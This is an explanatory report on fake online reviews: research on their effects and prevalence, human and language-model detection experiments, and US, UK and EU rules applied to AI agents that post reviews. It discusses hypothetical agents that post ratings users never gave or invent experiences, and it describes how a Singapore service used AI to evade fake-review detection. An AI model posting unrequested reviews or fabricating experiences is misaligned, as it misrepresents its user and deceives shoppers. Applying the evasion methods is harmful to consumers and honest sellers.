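The researchers followed about 1,500 products whose sellers had asked for reviews in these groups. In the weeks after a seller started buying reviews, the number of new reviews per week roughly doubled and the average rating rose. The rating fell back within two to four weeks, while the product's sales rank stayed higher for more than four. Sales dropped significantly once the seller stopped buying reviews. Amazon eventually deleted about half of these products' reviews and seemed to pick the fake ones, but the deletions took more than 100 days on average, by which time the seller had benefited.

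A seller who buys reviews may also cut the price or advertise in the same week, so a rise in sales doesn't prove that the reviews caused it. To isolate the effect of the reviews, He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio used a short period in which Amazon deleted reviews in bulk. Products whose sellers had bought reviews just before the deletions didn't get the usual boost but were otherwise similar to products whose sellers bought reviews at other times. Comparing the two groups showed that the fake reviews increased sales.

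### Who loses

Some economists have argued that bought reviews might do little harm. A good new product has no reviews, so few people buy it and review it. If the sellers who paid for reviews to solve this problem mostly had good products, the fake reviews would work like advertising, and buyers would end up with products they liked. Honest ratings should then stay high after the seller stops paying.

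After the fake-review campaigns ended, the share of one-star reviews rose substantially, including for new products, and these reviews complained more about quality than other one-star reviews did. Ratings are an imperfect measure of harm because a buyer who expected a superb garlic press may give a low rating to an average one, though that buyer has still been misled.

Experiments give rough estimates of the harm fake reviews do. In one, described in Axios' *Fake online reviews lead shoppers to overpay, new study says* (2022), shoppers who saw fake written reviews were 7 percentage points more likely to buy faulty products. In a separate survey, fake reviews led people to overpay by about 12% on average. Frequent Amazon customers were more easily misled. This surprised Robert Metcalfe, an economist and one of the researchers, because economists usually expect experience to help.

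Fake reviews also hurt honest sellers. Research on 1,500 Amazon products promoted in the same kind of Facebook group, described in UCLA Anderson Review, estimated that sellers who bought reviews sold 27.2% more units on average despite raising their prices, while honest competitors lost market share and profits to lower-quality products. Osborne (2026) points out in *Five Stars Only*, a report for the campaign group Canadian Anti-Monopoly Project, that this tempts honest sellers to buy reviews themselves. Osborne also describes specialised websites that coordinate people or bots to post fake reviews, and cites reports that Canadian professional practices have paid for fake Google reviews.

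Gu, Cao and Fang (2026), in *Review Manipulation and Filtering on Digital Platforms*, found that manipulated reviews on Apple's App Store raised an app's sales ranking within a week, even when the reviews were negative. Someone who posts fake one-star reviews of a rival's app may therefore be helping the rival.

A study by Yi Cao, an accounting professor at George Mason University, suggests that fake praise can also backfire. It covers businesses that Yelp had marked with a "Consumer Alert", a prominent warning that usually stays up for about 90 days. Scripps News' *Why fake positive reviews may hurt businesses more than help* (2026) reports that these businesses can damage their reputation and lose consumers' trust. But every business in the study had been publicly accused, so the result shows the harm from being caught, not from buying fake reviews in general. Even if being caught costs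 a business ten times what undetected fakes would earn it, buying them is profitable on average unless the chance of being caught is above one in eleven. That chance may be low, since Yelp reported in February 2026 that it had placed 128 alerts for evidence of paid reviews and 363 for suspicious review activity.

### How many reviews are fake

Nobody can count fake reviews directly, because a good one looks real, so researchers have looked for places where fakes should be more common. Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier (2014, summarised in He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio) reasoned that an independent hotel whose owner has no other hotels gains more from faking reviews than other hotels do. They compared reviews of such hotels on Expedia, where a reviewer had to have booked through the site, with those on Tripadvisor, where anyone could post. The differences were consistent with manipulation. The same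 method wouldn't work on Amazon, where people hired to write fake reviews actually buy the product.

Luca and Zervas (2016), in *Fake It Till You Make It*, used Yelp's filter, which had flagged roughly 16% of restaurant reviews as suspicious or fake. The filter must miss some fake reviews and flag some real ones. But it flagged more reviews for restaurants with low ratings, independent restaurants and those with more close competitors, which have the most reason to cheat.

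The UK's Department for Business and Trade estimated in 2023 that at least one in ten product reviews on third-party shopping sites was likely to be fake (cited in Meng, Harvey and colleagues, 2025, *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*). Most of the fakes were positive. The department counted a review as fake if it didn't reflect a genuine experience and aimed to mislead, whether a person or an AI system had written it.

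### How many are machine-written

McGraw Hill's *Fake online reviews become more common with AI* (2025) describes a study of 73 million reviews of home, legal and medical services. More than 10 million of them, or about 14%, were fake, and more than 2 million, or about 3%, were partly or entirely AI-generated. The study counted fake and AI-generated reviews separately, so these figures don't show how many reviews were both.

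The highest recent figure comes from Zillow, an American property website where clients review estate agents. The company Originality.ai ran its own AI-text detector on more than 10,000 of these reviews and classed 23.7% of those from 2025 as AI-written, compared with 3.63% in 2019, according to Walter-Warner's *Zillow is flooded with AI-written agent reviews*. Originality.ai benefits when people worry about AI text, and its chief executive used the result to warn of a "credibility crisis".

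The 2019 figure shows roughly how often the tool mistakes human writing for AI writing. ChatGPT didn't come out until late 2022, and hardly anyone was using AI to write estate agent reviews in 2019, so nearly all of that 3.63% must be false alarms. If the tool still misjudges human writing at the same rate, and catches all AI writing, the true share of AI-written reviews for 2025 is (23.7 − 3.63) / (100 − 3.63), or about 21%. If it misses some AI writing, the share is higher.

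That still wouldn't mean that a fifth of the reviews are fake. The subheading of Walter-Warner's article calls them "fraudulent AI posts", but the tool measured how the text was written, not whether the client had bought a house. Some of the reviews may be made up, while others may come from satisfied clients who asked a chatbot to turn two lines into a paragraph, as the hotel guest does at level 2.

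### Can people or language models tell?

Meng and colleagues tested whether readers can recognise machine-written reviews. They randomly selected 25 human-written reviews from a sample of Amazon's home and kitchen reviews, then had OpenAI's o1 model write 25 more from product descriptions. They told the model to vary the length and include slang, some misspellings and personal memories suggesting the reviewer had used the product. They then asked 288 UK adults, chosen to resemble the national population in age, sex and ethnicity, to judge all 50 reviews one at a time.

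Participants correctly distinguished human-written reviews from machine-generated ones 50.8% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They judged 65.8% of the human-written reviews to be real, but also 64.2% of the generated ones. Their average confidence was 67 out of 100, and the more confident participants were no more accurate. Familiarity with language models didn't help either, though younger people did slightly better.

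Earlier research also found that people tend to believe reviews. In experiments reported by the University of South Florida (2025), people who knew that exactly half of 20 reviews were fake still judged an average of 11.38 to be real.

Meng and colleagues then gave the same 50 reviews to seven leading language models of early 2025, three times each. None did better than chance. On average, the models identified about 9% of the generated reviews, while people identified 35.8%. Grok-3 classified every review as real. The o1 model, which had written the generated reviews, identified one correctly just once in 75 attempts.

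People and models made different mistakes. The more stars a review gave, the more often people called it fake, so they wrongly rejected genuine praise and accepted invented complaints. The models were more likely to classify longer reviews as human-written, which made them much better at recognising long human-written reviews but worse at catching long generated ones.

Both habits worked particularly badly on this set of reviews. The human-written ones averaged 4.4 stars and the generated ones 3.9, so readers who distrusted high ratings were more likely to reject the human-written reviews. The generated reviews were also longer, averaging 66 words against 36, largely because a few were very long. Distrusting high ratings would work somewhat better in the Facebook market, where sellers pay only for five-star reviews.

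The experiment has other limits. It used only 25 generated reviews, so one or two unusual ones can change the results. Newer models may be better at judging reviews, and also at writing ones that nobody can identify as machine-written. Sellers may have paid for some of the human-written reviews, since the team chose them for having human authors, not for being honest.

The paper's full title calls generated reviews indistinguishable to "humans and machines", which overstates the evidence, because the seven models were general-purpose chatbots without special training for the task. Meng and colleagues cite work from 2022 in which a specially trained model detected AI-written reviews well although people struggled, and later work in which detectors failed on text from an unknown model. For *Combat AI With AI* (2023), researchers generated fake restaurant reviews with OpenAI's older GPT-3 and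 also tried to detect them. They noted that such reviews cost considerably less than fakes from human writers.

The Zillow figures also suggest that software can detect at least some AI writing. A tool that couldn't would have flagged about the same share of reviews in 2019 and 2025, but the share rose more than sixfold. The most likely reason detection worked here is that Zillow's reviewers weren't trying to hide their use of AI, whereas Meng and colleagues had told their model to make spelling mistakes. If so, detectors are better at catching people who use AI openly than people who disguise it. An honest client who pastes in a chatbot's tidy paragraph would be flagged more easily than a review broker who has learned from the research how to avoid detection.

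### What a perfect detector would find

A detector that could always tell whether a person or a machine wrote a review would still be poor at identifying fake reviews. The table uses invented numbers to break down 1,000 reviews, with one in ten fake, as in the UK estimate.

| | Genuine experience and opinion | Fake |
|---|---|---|
| Written by a person | 750 | 70 |
| Written by AI | 150 | 30 |

A perfect detector of AI writing would flag 180 reviews, 150 of them from real customers, and miss 70 of the 100 fakes. If honest customers used AI agents to write 600 of the 900 genuine reviews, and every faker switched to AI too, the detector would catch all 100 fakes but also flag those 600 genuine reviews. A site that deleted everything flagged would then lose six honest reviews for each fake it removed.

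The text of a review can't show whether the reviewer had the experience it describes. "Lovely breakfast, terrible lift" could come from a guest or from somebody who has only read other guests' complaints, and an agent could turn either person's notes into the same paragraph. Travellers can't solve this by reading more carefully, and Osborne finds that awareness campaigns do little against fake reviews. The marketing researchers Mudambi and Schuff titled their July 2026 commentary "Online consumer reviews can no longer be trusted". But according to Temple University's *Can online reviews be trusted?* (2026), they don't consider reviews worthless and want platforms, businesses and consumers to get better at evaluating them.

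Platforms can check evidence that readers can't see, such as whether the reviewer bought the product, whether a real person holds the account and what else the account has done. Meng and colleagues conclude that review systems without trustworthy purchase checks are now open to automated fraud. But the people recruited on Facebook would pass both a purchase check and an identity check, so a site also has to look at behaviour across many accounts. Two accounts may review the same obscure product by chance, but forty accounts that keep reviewing the same dozen obscure products probably found them in the same place. Yelp staff also infiltrate online groups where people trade or sell reviews, which can expose payments that don't appear in review text or purchase records.

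Agents will make reviewers' behaviour harder to interpret. Thousands of honest users with the same agent and the same standing instruction might all post two days after delivery, in similar prose and mostly with high scores. That could look like a coordinated campaign, while a hired reviewer who waits ten days and adds photographs looks like a keen customer. A site could learn to recognise the agents' pattern and allow those reviews, but it would then also allow the three-star hotel review at level 4, which is posted from a real person's account with a real booking and years of normal activity, even though the guest never gave an opinion of the hotel.

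## What the 2024 US rule on fake reviews says about agents

The main US rule on fake reviews would probably allow that three-star review too. It bans false claims about what a reviewer experienced, but not about what the reviewer thought. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, adopted the rule (16 CFR Part 465) in August 2024, and it took effect on 21 October.

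Everything the rule forbids was already illegal under Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive practices in commerce. The FTC (2024) wanted a separate rule to make offenders easier to punish. A 2021 Supreme Court decision had ended the agency's quickest way to get money back for consumers, leaving one that required an administrative case and then a lawsuit. When a company breaks a specific rule, the FTC can go straight to court for compensation, and for civil penalties if the company did so knowingly.

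### What the rule forbids

Under the rule, a "business" is a person, partnership or company that sells products or services. A "consumer review" is an evaluation that a real or supposed consumer submits to a website, or part of one, that exists to display such evaluations. A star rating with no text counts as a review. One review platform told the FTC that bare ratings were virtually useless, but the agency replied that people may still rely on them and on averages that include them. The "reviewer" is the author or purported author of the review, so an invented customer is also a reviewer.

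Section 465.2 deals with fakes. A business may not write, create or sell a review that materially misrepresents any of the following:

1. that the reviewer exists
2. that the reviewer used the product or otherwise had experience with it
3. what that experience was

Readers also expect the verdict to be the reviewer's own, but this list doesn't include that. When a trade association asked whether the third item concerned the reviewer's experience or opinion, the FTC said it meant what actually happened when the person used the product. FTC staff confirm in published answers to businesses' questions that the section doesn't apply to reviewers who say they like something when they don't. A hotel guest who lay awake would misstate their experience by writing "I slept soundly," but giving five stars to a hotel they hated would misstate their opinion.

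A reviewer's experience can also be partial. The trade association asked about someone who had tasted a restaurant's food without visiting it. The FTC considered this a legitimate experience, provided the reviewer didn't present it as more than it was. By the same reasoning, a traveller who cancelled a trip could honestly review the hotel's refund process but not its rooms.

The rule doesn't forbid using AI to write reviews. The FTC noted that AI tools make realistic fakes quick and cheap to produce, and that the rule covers AI-generated reviews. But like a review written by a person, a review written by AI breaks section 465.2 only if it misrepresents one of the three things above. The FTC also reworded the section so that it wouldn't ban virtual influencers, computer-generated characters that promote products.

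Other sections cover payment, insiders and fake popularity. Some of them also apply to testimonials, which are advertising messages that consumers are likely to take as a real person's opinion or experience. The table lists the main provisions and what someone must have known to violate each one.

| Section | What it forbids | Knowledge required |
|---|---|---|
| 465.2(a) | A business writing, creating or selling a fake review or testimonial | None specified |
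| 465.2(b) | A business buying a fake review of something it sells, or spreading a fake testimonial about it | Knew or should have known it was fake |
| 465.2(c) | A business getting fake reviews from insiders or their close relatives for another website | Knew or should have known they were fake |
| 465.4 | A business paying for reviews on condition that they are positive, or negative | None specified |
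| 465.5(a) | An officer or manager reviewing the business without clearly disclosing the connection | None specified |
| 465.8 | Anyone selling or obtaining fake likes, followers and similar counts that misrepresent influence for a commercial purpose | Knew or should have known they were fake |

Under section 465.4, the condition on a payment can be implied. A steakhouse that emails customers to offer a coupon for describing how much they "loved" their visit implies that only happy customers will get one. An agent whose user had told it to look for discounts might draw the same conclusion and post a five-star review to get the coupon. The steakhouse would have broken the rule by making the offer, but FTC staff say that consumers who accept money for a five-star review don't violate this section.

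Section 465.5 poses a risk for business managers who let AI agents post reviews for them. Suppose a hotel manager tells a personal AI agent to rate every place they stay, then spends a night at their own hotel. If the agent posts five stars without mentioning the job, the manager may have "created" an undisclosed insider review without knowing it exists. The section also restricts managers who ask employees, relatives or "agents" of the business for reviews. The FTC uses "agents" to mean those who promote the company, such as advertising and public relations firms, not AI systems.

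Unlike the definition of a fake review, the definition of a fake like or follow covers opinions. It includes any "generated by bots" and any that don't reflect a real person's activities, opinions, findings or experiences. An agent's unrequested like seems to fit this definition. A like that the user asked for is less clear, because the user chose it but software carried it out. FTC staff distinguish bots from "real people who chose to follow" an account, which suggests that the choice matters more. Either way, section 465.8 is unlikely to apply to a user whose agent likes a former colleague's post, because the user hasn't sold the like or used it to exaggerate their own influence for commercial gain.

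### Penalties and what a business should have known

A business can break the rule without owing a penalty. Courts can impose civil penalties only if the business had "actual knowledge or knowledge fairly implied" that its conduct was unfair or deceptive and that the rule prohibited it. This requirement applies even to provisions that don't mention knowledge. The FTC can seek compensation for consumers regardless of what the business knew.

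The maximum penalty was $51,744 per violation when the FTC published the rule, and an inflation adjustment raised it to $53,088 in January 2025. If a court counted every review as a separate violation, 1,000 fake reviews could cost a company up to about $53 million. But courts decide how to count violations, and they must weigh several factors that may make the penalty much lower.

The "should have known" standard requires businesses to respond to clear warning signs, but not to investigate every review they pay for. These signs include reviews that appear implausibly soon after purchase, arrive in large numbers within a short time or describe the wrong product. Agents acting for honest customers could produce the first two signs. A business that simply invites all its buyers to post reviews is exempt from this part of the rule, even if it offers everyone a discount. The problem would mostly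 affect a company that hires someone to hand out free samples in return for reviews, because it might have to find out whether reviewers or their agents had tried the samples.

### The rule applied to the five levels

At levels 1 and 2, where the guest states the verdict and the agent helps with the wording, a review does not violate section 465.2 if its facts are true. If the agent invents a detail at level 2 or 3, such as a friendly waiter at breakfast, the review misstates the guest's experience, though at level 3 the guest can delete the detail before the review is posted.

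Whether level 4 breaks the rule depends on what the agent posts. Suppose it gives three stars with no text while the guest is asleep. The guest exists and did stay at the hotel. The three stars may not be the guest's opinion, but section 465.2 doesn't cover misstated opinions. The rule does cover implied claims, but probably not the implication that a three-star rating reflects a three-star experience. Almost any false opinion implies something about the experience behind it, so counting such implications would leave little of the distinction the FTC drew. A written review is riskier, because "the room was quiet" is a claim about what happened, and the agent may have guessed it.

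Timing can also make a level 4 rating misleading. In November 2024 the FTC filed a complaint against Sitejabber, an AI-enabled review platform. According to Courthouse News, the platform inflated its clients' averages by collecting ratings when customers paid, before they had used the product or service. Sitejabber agreed to stop using these ratings to mislead consumers. The case was separate from the rule, but an agent that rated a blender as soon as the order confirmation arrived would also give the false impression that the buyer had used it.

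At level 5, a review of a cancelled stay describes an experience the guest never had. When the furious guest also posts from two new accounts and a spouse's account, the new accounts represent guests who don't exist, and the spouse's review is false unless the spouse stayed too.

Even so, the guest wouldn't be liable at any of the five levels. FTC staff say ordinary consumers can't be liable under the rule for what they say or leave out in reviews. The provisions on review content apply only to businesses. Read literally, "business" would include a plumber who reviews a holiday hotel, since a plumber sells services, but the FTC has explained that the rule is limited to commercial practices. The plumber would face liability for telling an agent to post praise of the plumbing firm from invented customers. People who make a business of writing fake reviews and influencers who lie about having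 used a product can also be liable.

The staff answers aren't binding and provide no safe harbour. The rule also gives private parties no right to sue, so a hotel harmed by the four one-star reviews would have to rely on other law, such as defamation.

### Does the company that sells the agent write the review?

The company behind the agent might be liable if the user isn't. It sells services, so it is a business under the rule, and section 465.2(a) isn't limited to reviews of a company's own products. Whether the company "writes, creates or sells" what its agent posts is unsettled. Neither the rule nor the staff answers address personal agents.

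"Sells" is the least natural fit. It describes a broker who charges for twenty five-star reviews, whereas people who subscribe to an agent pay for many kinds of tasks, most of them unrelated to reviews.

The company would have a harder time arguing that it doesn't "write" or "create" the reviews, because its software chooses the words and submits the form, and the FTC intended the rule to cover AI-generated reviews. During the rulemaking, one commenter suggested a loophole in which a business has one person dictate a false review and another type it. The FTC replied that a business paying for the transcription would still be creating the review. A trade association then asked the FTC to confirm that a business can't have written or created a review when "a real consumer authors" it. The FTC declined, saying it was unsure what this meant and that a business might employ a real consumer to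 write fifty reviews under different names.

But both of the FTC's examples involve a business that set out to produce fakes. The company behind a general-purpose agent could argue that its customer is the author and that it only supplied a writing tool, as the maker of a word processor does. The rule's definition of a consumer review also refers to something "submitted by the consumer", although it includes purported consumers.

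Perhaps the answer should depend on who supplied the false part. If a user dictates a lie about a hotel and the agent corrects the spelling, it would be odd to say the agent's maker wrote the lie. The word processor comparison is much weaker when the user has said only "rate everything I buy" and the agent claims that a blender the user gave to a cousin "works beautifully in my kitchen". The user never made that claim, so if the company didn't write it, nobody did. On this view the company might owe compensation for an unintended falsehood, since section 465.2(a) doesn't require knowledge, but it would owe a penalty only if it knew enough about what it was doing.

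### The Rytr case

The FTC has already reversed its position once on a company whose AI wrote reviews. Rytr, a small American company, sold a writing assistant that could generate reviews and other text. In September 2024, before the new rule took effect, the FTC published a complaint accusing Rytr of violating Section 5 of the FTC Act.

The FTC alleged that Rytr produced detailed reviews containing specific claims unrelated to anything the user had typed. These claims would almost certainly be false for any user who published them. Some subscribers had generated hundreds or even thousands of reviews, according to Rytr's records. The FTC accused Rytr of giving its customers the means to deceive people. It also alleged that offering the service was itself an unfair practice, likely to flood the market with fake reviews.

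Rytr settled, and the order barred it from selling any service dedicated to generating reviews or testimonials, or promoted for that purpose. The commissioners approved the order in December 2024 by three votes to two, with Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak dissenting. Ferguson argued that the same reasoning would condemn makers of pencils, printers and smartphones, since someone might use any of these to produce a false advertisement. He also warned that treating a general tool as illegal because of possible fraud could strangle a promising technology "in its cradle".

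Ferguson became chairman the following year. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan told the FTC to review its past orders and try to change or cancel any that unduly burdened AI innovation. In December 2025 Ferguson and Mark Meador, the two commissioners named on the decision, cancelled the Rytr order with the company's consent. The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* lists at least three situations in which someone who supplies a tool or material can be liable for a customer's deception:

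1. The supplier gives sellers deceptive marketing material, which they use to mislead consumers.
2. The product or service is inherently deceptive.
3. The supplier knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will use the product to violate Section 5.

The commissioners found that none of these applied. Rytr hadn't created deceptive marketing material itself, and its tool had legitimate uses, such as producing a first draft for a customer to edit. The third ground failed because the complaint didn't allege that anyone had published the reviews, let alone that Rytr knew, or should have known, that anyone had used them illegally. The unfairness claim failed because the complaint contained too little evidence of likely harm to consumers, and none that any harm outweighed the tool's benefits.

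The point about publication is strong, because a false review misleads nobody unless it is posted. The comparison with pencils is less convincing. A pencil doesn't add details the customer never mentioned, such as a friendly waiter, and invented details were central to the original complaint. The later decision deals with them mainly by noting that customers could edit the drafts. That defence is reasonable for a tool that leaves the customer to post the review, but it would be poor for an agent that posts at level 4, where the user doesn't see the draft.

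The decision doesn't settle how section 465.2(a) applies to agents either. It interprets Section 5, and its three grounds concern companies that help others to deceive, whereas section 465.2(a) applies to a business that writes or creates a fake itself. Agent makers could still cite the decision in their favour, because the commissioners treated Rytr's customers, not Rytr, as the potential creators of false reviews. But the FTC reached opposite conclusions on the same facts within about a year, so companies can't assume the current view will last.

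### If the agent has read "I never stayed there"

The third ground matters most for agents. Suppose a user types, "I never stayed there, but the owner is a crook, so give the place one star and say the room was filthy." The agent writes and posts the review. Does the agent's maker have reason to know what the user is doing?

One obstacle is that the customer must be violating Section 5, which covers practices in or affecting commerce. A review motivated by a private grudge may not qualify, but a review of a hotel almost certainly does if the customer owns a competing one.

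The company could also argue that it knew nothing because none of its employees read the message, just as a telephone company doesn't know that two callers are planning a fraud, even though its equipment carries every word. But a telephone network works the same way whatever the callers say, whereas the agent uses the user's message to decide what to write. The company also helped determine how the agent responds to such an admission. "Reason to know" is broader than actual knowledge, and a court might well find that a company had reason to know if it had tested its agent, seen it post reviews after such admissions and released it anyway.

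The company's records would also be more damaging than Rytr's. Rytr's records showed that large numbers of reviews had been generated, but not that anyone had published one or had lied. An agent's log could contain both the user's admission and the published review.

But if everything an agent reads counted as its maker's knowledge, companies would have a reason to build agents that read less. An agent that never opened the user's email wouldn't see a cancelled hotel booking, so it could post a glowing review without knowing that the user never stayed there. The FTC has addressed a similar problem with sellers who collect testimonials. Sellers needn't ask every customer about ties to the business, but if they routinely ask how customers found them, they shouldn't avoid looking at answers that might reveal such a tie. By the same reasoning, a maker wouldn't need to have its agent search ten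 years of email for proof of a hotel stay, but couldn't let it ignore "I never stayed there" in the user's instruction. A cancellation email that the agent read three weeks earlier, during another task, would fall between these two cases.

A company knows that any agent rating millions of purchases will sometimes, by mistake, review a product its user never opened. That general knowledge resembles what Rytr knew about its heavy users, and the 2025 decision suggests it isn't enough for the third ground.

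### Enforcement so far

The FTC has enforced the rule against sellers who praised themselves. The first case to allege a violation, against Growth Cave, focused on false earnings claims, but DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, notes that it also involved testimonials from people who hadn't disclosed that they worked for the company. On 22 December 2025 the FTC announced that its staff had sent warning letters to ten companies (Keller and Heckman, *FTC Warns 10 Companies to Comply with the Consumer Review Rule*). The agency didn't name the companies, and a passage quoted in Gennaro's *FTC Warns 10 Companies About Their Consumer Reviews* (2025) explains that the letters weren't formal findings of a violation.

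In April 2026 the FTC brought a case against TruHeight, which sold supplements that it claimed would help children and teenagers grow taller. The FTC alleged that employees had written several thousand five-star reviews on the company's website, which were presented as customers' reviews until at least November 2024. TruHeight also allegedly gave away or discounted products in exchange for five-star reviews. According to Truth in Advertising, a consumer group, the complaint also accused the company of buying more than 150 fake social media profiles, run by bots that posted software-generated comments on TruHeight's own pages. TruHeight agreed to a $4 million judgment, most of which the FTC said it would suspend because the company couldn't pay. According to the FTC, the final order required TruHeight to pay $750,000 and banned fake or incentivised reviews.

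A larger case followed on 11 May 2026, when the Justice Department, acting for the FTC, and the state of Illinois sued Premium Home Service and its owner, Yosef Bernath. The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, Civil Penalty Judgments, and Other Relief* (2026) accuses the Chicago-area company of posing as thousands of local repair firms across the country. The address of one supposed electrician was a donut shop. A reviewer called "Lance Smith" gave five stars to 29 of these invented firms in different cities in or around January 2024, and one firm's reply thanked him as "James". The company's customer database had no record of Smith. Of 142 reviews of the company's app in Google's store, 61 were five-star reviews from accounts that appeared to date from the same month.

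These allegations have not been proven, though the complaint quotes the defendants as admitting that third parties had created some reviews that weren't legitimately from customers. Many of the reviews it describes date from before the rule took effect, so civil penalties under the rule will presumably depend on later ones. The complaint alleges that the defendants kept producing fakes after the FTC began investigating in February 2024.

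Outside suppliers helped produce the fakes in both cases. TruHeight paid a vendor for its automated profiles, and Premium Home Service used firms that specialise in raising businesses' search rankings. The rule covers businesses that write, sell or buy fake reviews. But the TruHeight order names only the company and its two principals, and the Premium Home Service complaint only the company and its owner.

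## What platforms must check, and what their own rules allow

The US rule exempts websites that only host reviews, so a booking site doesn't break it by displaying a fake review that someone else posted. Britain requires any business that publishes reviews to look for fakes and remove them. The EU requires businesses to check reviews if they tell readers the reviews come from real customers.

### Britain's test of genuine experience

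The British ban on fake reviews is part of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 and took effect in April 2025. The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) enforces it, and its *Fake reviews* (2025) explains how to comply. The ban covers anyone who submits or commissions fake reviews in the course of business, anyone who publishes them, and anyone who offers to help traders do either.

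Under the Act, a consumer review is a review of anything relevant to a buying decision. It can be text, a video or a star rating, and its author doesn't have to be a consumer. A rating that an agent writes and posts is therefore a consumer review.

A review is fake if it "purports to be, but is not, based on a person's genuine experience". The reviewer needn't have paid for the product or finished using it. The CMA accepts a review from someone who received the product as a gift, or from a hotel guest who left early because the place felt unsafe.

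Unlike the main US provision, this test also covers some opinions. The CMA's first example of a fake review is one stating that a product met expectations when it didn't. By that example, a five-star review from a guest who hated the hotel is fake.

Whether a rating is fake at level 4, where the agent picks the stars and posts them without showing the user, depends on what "based on" means. If the agent gives three stars because it found the guest's late-night message about the lift, the rating is based at least partly on something the guest experienced. If it found nothing and gave four stars because the hotel averages 4.3, the rating reflects nothing about the guest's stay except that it happened. It still looks like a guest's judgement of a stay, so on a plain reading it is fake. The CMA wrote its guidance before agents could easily do this, and a court might read the words more generously.

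The guest would probably not be liable, since the ban concerns commercial practices. The agent's maker faces more legal risk than in the US, because "submitting" a review means supplying it with a view to publication, which describes what a posting agent does better than the American "writes, creates or sells". The maker could reply that the guest submitted the review and the agent was only the means. The separate ban on helping others applies to services for traders, so it would cover an agent sold to hotels for praising themselves, but apparently not one sold to guests.

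When Meta launched its personal agent, Muse, in Britain on 24 November 2026, the CMA (2026) confirmed that consumer law applies to such agents as it does to any other product. Companies must describe their agents clearly to customers and must not leave out key information. A company that advertised "never write a review again" would presumably have to explain whose opinions the agent would post.

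### What counts as a reasonable step

Businesses that publish reviews must take "reasonable and proportionate steps" to keep fake ones off their pages. At a minimum, the CMA expects them to publish a policy that bans fake reviews and explains how they treat paid ones, and to assess the risk that fakes will appear. Where there is a risk, they also need ways to detect suspicious reviews, investigate them and act on the findings, and they must regularly check that these measures work.

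How much checking a platform must do depends on how it collects reviews. A shop that shows reviews only from its own customers can match them to its sales records, so it needs to do less checking than an open platform where anyone can rate any business. A shortage of money or staff does not excuse inadequate checks. A business that displays ratings from another site must have good reason to trust that site's checks. A business that hires an outside firm to monitor its reviews is still responsible for them, according to the CMA's *Short guide for businesses*. While the guidance was in draft, the Coalition for Trusted Reviews, an industry group, told the CMA that platforms expected to interpret it flexibly.

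The CMA's list of warning signs includes a group of reviews by different people from the same internet address, which would also flag honest people who use agents. Agents such as OpenAI's dots work from cloud computers, so hundreds of unconnected guests could reach a booking site through a few addresses.

Deleting all of those reviews could itself be a breach. The CMA warns that removing a genuine negative review may mislead people as much as publishing a fake positive one, and it wants sites to consider leaving a suspicious review out of the average until they have investigated it. A site can quickly ask a guest for a booking number, but to learn whether a three-star rating was the guest's own judgment, it would have to email the guest, and the agent might reply instead.

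British law also covers what sites calculate from reviews, such as average scores, review counts and AI-written summaries. Agents that mostly copy a hotel's existing average inflate the number of ratings without adding any guest's opinion. A site that knew about these agents and still displayed the inflated count would be hard to defend.

The CMA gave businesses three months to adjust, then looked at the websites of more than 100. The CMA's *Online consumer reviews* reports that 54 of them might not have been complying, in some cases because they seemed to have no policy against fake reviews. The CMA wrote to all 54, and 90% made changes.

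In March 2026 the CMA opened its first five investigations into reviews under the new Act (CMA, *Fake and misleading reviews*). It is looking into whether the funeral company Dignity asked staff to praise its crematoria, whether Pasta Evangelists gave undisclosed discounts for five-star reviews, and whether Just Eat's rating system inflated some restaurants' and grocers' scores. The other two cases concern one-star reviews that Feefo moderated and that allegedly never appeared on the car sales site Autotrader. The CMA had reached no conclusions when it announced the cases. It can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover without going to court. Cochrane (2026), in *Direct consumer enforcement*, reports that the CMA had opened 20 investigations under the new powers by mid-October 2026, covering all kinds of consumer law, and had imposed more than £11.8 million in fines since April.

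The five cases concern sellers that sought praise and platforms that handled ratings badly, and none involves an AI agent. Regulators also find these practices the easiest to prove, because companies keep emails and code.

The CMA also advises shoppers, but some of its advice is outdated. It suggests being wary of reviews that seem too slick, but participants in Meng and colleagues' experiment couldn't tell generated reviews from human ones. It also says three- and four-star reviews are unlikely to be fake. That makes sense for reviews bought by sellers, who pay for five stars, but an agent guessing a guest's rating will often choose three or four.

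### The EU's two points

An annex to the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive lists practices that are always unfair, including two points on reviews that have applied since May 2022. Point 23b forbids a business to state that reviews come from consumers who have used or bought a product unless it has taken reasonable and proportionate steps to check. Point 23c forbids promoting products by submitting false consumer reviews or endorsements, or by commissioning someone else to submit them. It also forbids misrepresenting reviews or "social endorsements", such as likes.

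The duty to check therefore depends on what the site claims. Point 23b doesn't apply to a site that makes no claim about its reviewers, though another article of the directive requires the site to tell readers whether and how it makes sure that reviews come from real customers. It can comply by saying that it doesn't check. In Britain, sites must look for fakes whatever they tell their readers.

"Used or purchased" is a fairly easy standard to meet. If a user buys a blender and gives it to a cousin, and the user's agent then posts a four-star rating, the shop can truthfully say that the rating came from a buyer, even though nobody who has used the blender was involved. The agent's role probably doesn't change this, although an agent isn't a consumer. The point concerns where reviews originate, and the EU legislators who added it gave the example of requesting information to verify that the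 consumer used or bought the product. An agent working from the customer's account can supply the customer and order details needed for such a check.

Neither point requires the site to find out whether the customer holds the opinion in the review. Point 23c concerns promoting products, and a guest whose agent guesses their opinion wrong isn't promoting anything, even though the wrong guess could make the review "false".

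### One supplier in Singapore

On 30 September 2026, the Competition and Consumer Commission of Singapore announced its largest fake-review case by number of businesses. According to AsiaOne's *AI-generated reviews, paid Telegram reviewers* (2026), the sole director of Reputifly allegedly supplied fake reviews to about 100 businesses, including funeral directors, security firms, hair studios and restaurants. Packages cost $139 to $219.

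The director used generative AI to write the reviews with varied styles, local details and small imperfections. A later version of the service included an online dashboard that used a client's genuine four- and five-star Google reviews to produce new ones with matching details. Some of the new reviews described doubts at first and then a pleasant surprise. Clients could edit the drafts. People recruited through the messaging app Telegram were paid to post the finished text and star ratings, and were told to avoid duplicates.

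Shoppers are usually advised to look for generic praise, identical wording and an absence of minor complaints, and this service had a way around each. If a platform removed reviews, the supplier would replace up to 30% of those a client had bought. Removing up to that share would therefore have cost the supplier money without deterring its clients.

In the Singapore operation, software wrote the reviews and people posted them. An honest guest at level 2 supplies the verdict and has the agent post it. A rule against automated posting would have stopped that guest but not the Singapore operation.

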